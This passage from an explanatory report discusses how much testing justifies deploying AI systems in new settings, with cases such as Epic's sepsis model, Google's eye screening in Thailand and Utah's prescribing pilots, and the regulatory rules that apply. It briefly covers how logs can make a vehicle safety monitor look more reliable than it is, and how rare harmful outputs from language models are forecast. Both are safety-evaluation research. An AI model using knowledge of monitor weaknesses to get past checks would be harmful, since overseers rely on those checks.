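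They argue that people should use everything they know and not just report the worst case. That is sensible, but the 167 patients who had no reactions to the new dye provided little evidence that it was safer, because the same number given the old dye would have had a 78% chance of no reactions. The starting belief had already put the chance that the new dye was safer at nearly 90%.

### Near misses, simulation and hard cases

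Near misses are more common than disasters, so people can learn from them sooner. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a way to combine them with tests and field data to give a level of confidence for each kind of situation. But somebody has to establish how near misses relate to serious accidents. For example, Zhao and colleagues warn against judging safety from a falling rate of disengagements. A car might hand over control less often because it has become safer or because it notices danger less often.

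The records also have to be detailed enough to distinguish between kinds of error. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that decides whether to overrule a car's driving software. A log may record that the monitor was wrong without recording whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. They found that such a log can lead analysts to dangerously overestimate the monitor's reliability, even when they try to use the log cautiously. With better records, someone still has to judge whether the car would have crashed if the monitor hadn't braked.

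With language models, researchers can measure something like a near miss by asking the same question many times. A model that nearly always answers safely may still give a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured these small probabilities and used the highest ones to forecast the worst case among many more questions. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method helps forecast risk at a larger scale, but it assumes that the later questions are like the test questions, so it can't replace missing tests under new conditions.

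Simulation makes it practical to run millions of trials. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that checks the results can be trusted. Engineers can compare the simulator's results with real ones on the same cases, but agreement on ordinary cases doesn't guarantee agreement on rare ones. A simulated city where every pedestrian used the marked crossings would not have exposed the fault in Uber's software, however many miles the car drove there.

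Searching for hard cases can save a lot of testing. Suppose one in 1,000 of the robot's trips passes through roadworks. If it makes 300 such trips without failing, its failure rate at roadworks is below about 1%, and roadworks add at most 0.001 percentage points to its overall failure rate. The company would need about 300,000 ordinary trips to encounter roadworks that often by chance.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to language models. The method devotes more computing time to partial answers that look likely to end in the failure under study. But researchers have to specify a failure before they can search for it this way.

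### Staged release

An organisation can also release a system to a few users and expand as the clean record grows. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how fast it can safely expand. They try to show only that the system will probably have no mishap during the next period of use, not that it is safe for its whole life.

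Their calculation starts with the engineers' confidence, before release, that the system has no dangerous design fault. It then assumes the worst about how often the system would fail if it had one. The table shows how much future use the engineers can be 95% confident will be free of mishaps.

| Confidence before release that there is no dangerous fault | Future use covered |
| --- | --- |
| 92% | 5 times the use so far |
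| 82% | The same as the use so far |
| 72% | Half the use so far |
| 50% | One fifth of the use so far |
| 7% | One twenty-fifth of the use so far |

A record without mishaps covers a shorter future period when the fleet is growing. With 92% confidence, a year without a mishap covers a fleet of constant size for the next five years. If the company has been adding cars at a steady rate and continues to do so, the same record covers only about a year and a half. In another example, a fourfold increase in production cuts the period covered from 7.2 years to 4.5.

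The method also requires conditions to stay the same, so a summer without mishaps is weak evidence of safety in winter. A single mishap removes all the confidence the method has built up.

*SCSC Talk* (2022), a summary of a talk on autonomous systems, objects that arguments of this kind expose other road users to undue risk. Reynolds makes much the same objection to releasing a system early where mistakes do serious harm. Starting small limits how many people the system can injure, but it doesn't make the first stage safe, so that stage needs its own evidence, perhaps from a shadow trial, and someone who can take over from the system.

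### What an update does to the count

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a reliability claim only if they were run on the version of the software that the claim covers. A small change is unlikely to make all the old evidence worthless, but a bad fix can introduce a fault much worse than the one it removes.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old record survives. In their example, the engineers had 90% confidence in the old version before its road tests, and it has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. The number of further miles the new version needs depends on how sure they are that it is at least as safe:

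- If they are certain, it needs none.
- If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million.
- If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

The last figure is higher than the 69 million the old version needed. This is because the engineers had strong independent reasons to trust that version, and the calculation gives them only a weaker reason to trust the new one. If they have equally strong evidence about the new version itself, they should use it.

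The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city and the engineers are 99% or 80% sure that the new city is no more dangerous for it. A little doubt about whether safety will transfer can therefore add millions of miles of testing.

### Matching the number to the harm

The amount of testing should depend on what a failure costs. Suppose a company will accept an average loss of ten cents per case. Dividing that by the cost of a failure gives the highest acceptable failure rate, and the rule of three converts that rate into the number of trials needed.

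| Cost of one failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free trials needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10, to correct an email | 1% | 300 |
| $1,000, for a wrong payment | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| $1 million, for a serious accident | 0.00001% | 30 million |

Fewer trials are needed when mistakes can be undone. If staff catch and reverse nine out of ten wrong payments at almost no cost, the company can accept a failure rate of 0.1%, and 3,000 trials are enough. But it has to measure how many mistakes the staff actually catch.

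If one failure would be a catastrophe, the company should limit the chance of any failure over the system's whole life, rather than the average loss. Keeping that chance below 10% over a million uses requires a failure rate of about one in ten million, and showing that the system meets this rate again takes 30 million trials.

Waiting may also do harm when nobody can run enough trials. Kalra and Paddock note that a test can fail to show that a car is safer, and people then die in crashes that the car would have avoided. They recommend pilot studies, and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in.

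Another answer is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear power, under which nobody may assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 realistic trials without a failure would support that figure. Separate safety systems have to provide any further protection needed.

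Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together only once in 100 million if their failures were independent. But in experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, programs written by separate teams failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for any program. A backup that works in a completely different way is less likely to fail together with the main system, but engineers still have to test the two together.

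## Who has to prove that a system works in its new setting?

People who want to put a system to a new use don't always have to run realistic trials, which are expensive. Whether they do depends partly on what the law regulates. Some rules apply to a use that the maker states, such as finding eye disease in photographs. Others apply to a place, such as the streets of San Francisco, or to a model, however people use it. A system can therefore be put to a riskier use without triggering any rule, if the rules don't cover what changed.

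### What the maker says a product is for

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges this *intended use* mainly from labels and advertising, though it can also consider a product's design and how the company sells it. Before selling a device for a significantly different medical purpose, a company normally has to give the FDA evidence about that purpose.

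Most AI medical devices reach the market by a route called 510(k), in which the maker argues that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This inference from one system to another is allowed only if both products have the same intended use and any new technology doesn't raise different questions about safety. But the maker doesn't always have to test the product on patients. Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* cites a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market. About half came with reports of clinical performance studies, and the makers of a quarter said they had done none.

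The FDA generally doesn't regulate a chatbot as a medical device if the company sells it as an all-purpose assistant and tells people not to rely on it for diagnosis, even though many people ask it about their symptoms. The same model sold as an AI doctor would probably count as a device. Some software for clinicians is also exempt, provided they can check the basis of its recommendations themselves. The FDA loosened its guidance on that exemption in January 2026. Doctors may also use an approved device for a purpose the FDA never reviewed, because the agency regulates products, not the practice of medicine.

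Regulating products by their intended use makes sense. Nobody could test a chatbot on every medical question in advance, and if every product people used for their health counted as a medical device, search engines would need approval too. But this approach gives companies a reason to be vague about what their products are for. A company that states a medical purpose has to produce evidence, while a competitor that doesn't state one can end up with many of the same users without producing any.

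### A sepsis alarm and an eye test

Epic, whose records software runs in many American hospitals, supplied them with a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it without FDA review before Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent check in 2021.

Researchers looked back at 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found that Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert level within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It caught only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors hadn't given them timely antibiotics, or about one useful warning for every 38 stays flagged. The study covered a single hospital system, and different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap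 between the two AUROC figures. But a hospital that had bought the model as an alarm would care about how few useful warnings it gave.

Epic objected that the researchers had ignored the tuning each hospital was supposed to do before using the model. If so, customers couldn't rely on the published accuracy for an untuned model, and each needed to run a local study. In 2022 Epic released a revised version and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data. The advice was sensible, but many hospitals don't employ anyone who could follow it. The FDA's guidance that year treated sepsis alarms as devices, and in 2024 the agency authorised one from another company, Prenosis.

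Google's developers studied their own program in its new setting. It checked for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and had matched specialists on stored photographs. Beede and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use it in 11 Thai clinics. The program rejected 21% of the 1,838 photographs from the first months as too poor to grade, often because the nurses had no dark room to take them in. It then referred those patients to a specialist, who might be hours away, even if a nurse could see that the eye looked healthy. Slow internet connections also delayed screening. In one clinic, a two-hour outage cut the number of people screened that day from 200 to 100.

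Rejecting poor photographs was a cautious choice, and it probably prevented some wrong diagnoses. But it also meant travel for patients, a burden that could not show up in a collection of stored pictures. The nurses and researchers worked out changes to the procedure. In a larger Thai study of 7,651 patients at nine clinics, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) found that the program caught 91% of the cases that threatened sight, compared with 85% for local retina specialists, with about as many false alarms. The earlier problems in the clinics were therefore a poor guide to whether the program could ever work there, though they showed clearly what needed fixing.

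### Permission for a place

California regulates driverless cars in stages. A company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a driver, another to test without one, and a third to offer the cars to the public. To run the cars without a driver, it has to specify the operational design domain, meaning the conditions the cars are designed to drive in, and certify that it has tested them in similar conditions. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. A company that wants to add a city has to apply again, and the DMV can withdraw permission for part of the domain, as it did with Waymo's use of freeways in November 2026.

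This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to expand the system's use, and it applies to a change of setting even when the product and its purpose stay the same. The FDA's approach might not have covered the eye test's move from the laboratory to Thailand, since the test's purpose was the same in both.

The DMV still depends heavily on what companies tell it. In October 2023 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car operated by Waymo's rival Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had withheld the footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed that, but later admitted sending federal investigators a report that omitted the dragging.

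### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah grants permission to a single company for a single task, and only within the state. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for up to a year at a time, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees, to find out whether the rule should change. In October 2026 the office began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health diagnoses acne and issues the first prescription.

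The system may prescribe only a short list of drugs. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The system may not prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer children, pregnant or breastfeeding women, and anyone with severe acne. Supervision loosens in three stages, though the state's general description of them is rather different from the one in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

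| Stage | Plan reported for Nolla | State's general description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription |
| 2 | Up to the 500th patient, the system prescribes and a physician reviews its decisions daily | Physicians review decisions weekly |
| 3 | A physician checks a sample each week | Physicians check at least 10% each month |

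The state says a company can apply for the second stage only if physicians agreed with at least 95% of the system's decisions and the system turned away every patient it should have.

By the rule of three, if no patient in a group of 100 received a harmful prescription, the true rate could still be 3%, or 0.6% in a group of 500. Those rates are tolerable for a cream that may irritate the skin, but much too high for isotretinoin, an acne pill that causes severe birth defects, and Utah has excluded it. The office says it is less willing to allow a test the more harm a wrong answer does and the harder that harm is to undo.

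The agreement rate has some of the weaknesses it had with Watson. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but a reviewer who sees the system's choice first may be inclined to accept it. Physicians who judge from the same photographs and answers also can't detect what the photographs don't show. Reviewing only a sample of prescriptions is an even weaker check. If the system issued 500 prescriptions in a month and five were wrong, reviewers who checked a random 10% would have about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing none of the five. Over six months at that rate, they would almost certainly find at least one, if they could recognise it as wrong.

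A stage can also cover too many different uses. In an earlier pilot, the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The state kept it going and promised to involve the board more. It has since changed the condition for moving to lighter supervision. Originally, Doctronic needed 250 prescriptions in total, so renewing blood pressure pills could have qualified it to renew quite different drugs under lighter supervision. Now it needs 250 for each group of drugs. The office also took two drugs off the list.

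Passing a threshold also doesn't prove that a system's true agreement rate is that high. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a third company, Legion, to reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests. A system with a true rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing by luck. It would almost certainly fail the next stage, which requires more than 99% agreement on the next 1,000 requests, but by then it would be issuing prescriptions without prior approval.

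When something goes wrong, a named physician is responsible, because every prescription goes out under that person's licence. Companies must carry insurance or set money aside for claims, and patients can still sue. But Utah can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA had permitted its sale. A system may be subject to both a rule about where it is used and a rule about its stated use, and satisfying one doesn't satisfy the other.

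### Weapons

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires testing to show that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews in urgent cases. A weapon whose behaviour changes, for example through further machine learning, must be tested again.

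The directive covers weapons, so software that only recommends targets to a person generally falls outside it, much as a general chatbot falls outside the FDA's rules. The directive also does not specify how much testing is enough, so it matters who judges the results. The service that wants a weapon usually runs the trials, and may also assess the weapon's performance in war, as the Army did with Patriot.

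In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation as an independent check on weapons testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 people, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He argued that much of its work duplicated testing elsewhere in the Pentagon and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. But some duplication is useful when the first tester wants the weapon to pass. The military still had to test weapons realistically after the cuts, but fewer independent people were left to check whether it did.

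### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act also starts from a stated use. *Article 3* defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions. The sources for establishing that use include instructions and technical documents, but also promotional material and sales statements. A company that sells its chatbot by showing it diagnosing patients would therefore have trouble claiming later that it never meant the product for medicine.

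The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or form safety-related parts of regulated products. Military systems are exempt. Providers of high-risk systems must test them against measures suited to their intended purpose. The systems' data must also take account of the place and circumstances of use, so a provider would need some evidence that a program built around one hospital's practices suits the new setting before selling it abroad.

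These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

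Someone who puts an existing system to a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026) describes how a system built for ordinary purposes becomes high-risk when it is repurposed. An employer that uses a general writing assistant to rank job applicants, for example, may have to supply the evidence that it works for that task. This fits the idea that whoever proposes a new use should justify it, but the employer can't inspect the model's training, and CERRE warns that a general system's purpose is often hard to determine.

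*How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, in CEE Legal Matters, quotes the lawyer Dessislava Savova, who thinks the makers of such systems could argue that they never designed them for a particular high-risk purpose, as long as their documents don't mention one. Most of the responsibility would then move to the user. The 2026 amendment (text on EUR-Lex) gives the maker's account more weight in one respect, because whether a component has a safety function now depends on the purpose its provider determines.

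The Act also has rules for general-purpose models, in force since August 2025, and makers of the most powerful ones have to assess and reduce large-scale risks. These rules cover abilities that would otherwise reach thousands of products before anyone tested for them. Complying with them can't establish whether a model writes safe discharge notes on two particular wards. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the Act uses benchmark performance to help decide which models carry the most risk, so a poor benchmark could put a model in the wrong category.

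### What the developer and the deployer can each see

The developer knows the exact model version, the test questions, the instructions and tools used, and the failures already found. The deployer knows which cases come in, how carefully staff check the results, and where mistakes end up. Reynolds concludes that neither can justify the whole inference alone. For example, Epic knew how it had defined sepsis during training, but only someone with Michigan's records could count the patients whom doctors would otherwise have treated late.

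The developer and the deployer therefore owe each other information. The deployer needs to know when the model, its safety filters or its search tool changes, and needs outputs detailed enough to score. The developer needs reports of failures its own tests missed. If a vendor won't reveal what changed, Reynolds would treat the claim about the new version as unsupported rather than assume the changes are unimportant.

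He holds developers responsible for the uses they advertise and for failures they could have foreseen, and deployers for their own decisions. The hard case is a use that a developer never advertises but knows is common, such as asking a chatbot about chest pain. The developer can't see what happens to these users afterwards, and the users can't run a trial themselves. It seems better to ask the developer for proof, because it can at least study a sample of volunteers, as Bean and colleagues did. The AI Act partly addresses this case with the concept of *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. But the duty to plan for such misuse falls on providers of high-risk systems, and a general chatbot may not count as high-risk.

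### Should the burden fall on whoever proposes the new use?

Whoever proposes a new use expects to gain from it, can usually access the system and the data, and can wait. The people it might harm often have none of these advantages. If critics had to prove that a tool was dangerous before anyone stopped using it, they would first need access to it. The Michigan researchers could test Epic's model because their hospital already had the model and the records. Their results came after hundreds of hospitals had installed it.

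Salaudeen and colleagues propose a fairly light burden of proof. Before anyone deploys a system in a critical field such as health care, its developer would have to state which claims its evaluations support and why the evaluations are valid evidence for those claims. This requirement would have exposed the gap between Watson's quiz results and its cancer advice, but it wouldn't have produced the missing evidence.

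Gathering evidence that a system works in its new setting takes time, and people go without help in the meantime. Nolla's chief executive argues that AI can reach patients who would otherwise wait a long time or get no care. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that postponing them has only delayed the problem. The burden of proof also falls on new tools but not on existing practice. A fair rule would accept a tool if its proposer showed that it does no worse than current practice.

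Making developers pay for trials favours large firms. If a trial costs $1 million, a company that sells to 500 hospitals can recover it at $2,000 each, while a start-up with five customers needs $200,000 from each. Making hospitals pay instead shifts the disadvantage to poorer hospitals. Paragon Health Institute warns that certification by independent testers may cost more than rural hospitals can afford, which would leave the best-checked tools in the richest places.

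Paragon's alternative is software that compares each patient's scan with the images used to train and test the device, and warns the doctor if the scan is unusual. This could be cheap and, unlike a certificate, it would apply to the individual patient. But someone has to decide which differences count as unusual, and some that matter are easy to overlook, like the file format of the Toronto kidney images. The software would also need its own test before a hospital used it in place of a local trial.

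Sharing the cost seems more promising. A public body could keep a set of recent, unpublished cases from several kinds of hospital and test any company's tool on them for a small fee, so that a start-up wouldn't have to negotiate for records that a large firm already holds. Each hospital would then have to check only what is specific to it. Staged permission also helps small companies, because they can begin with a narrow, low-risk use and collect evidence as they go. Nolla could start with 100 acne patients instead of a trial of every drug a dermatologist might prescribe.

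Some would go further and let companies deploy when they like, then pay for any harm. Utah's insurance requirement relies partly on this approach, which works reasonably well when a patient can tell what went wrong, as with a cream that burns the skin. But a patient whose sepsis alarm never sounded may not know that the hospital had one, and is unlikely to sue.
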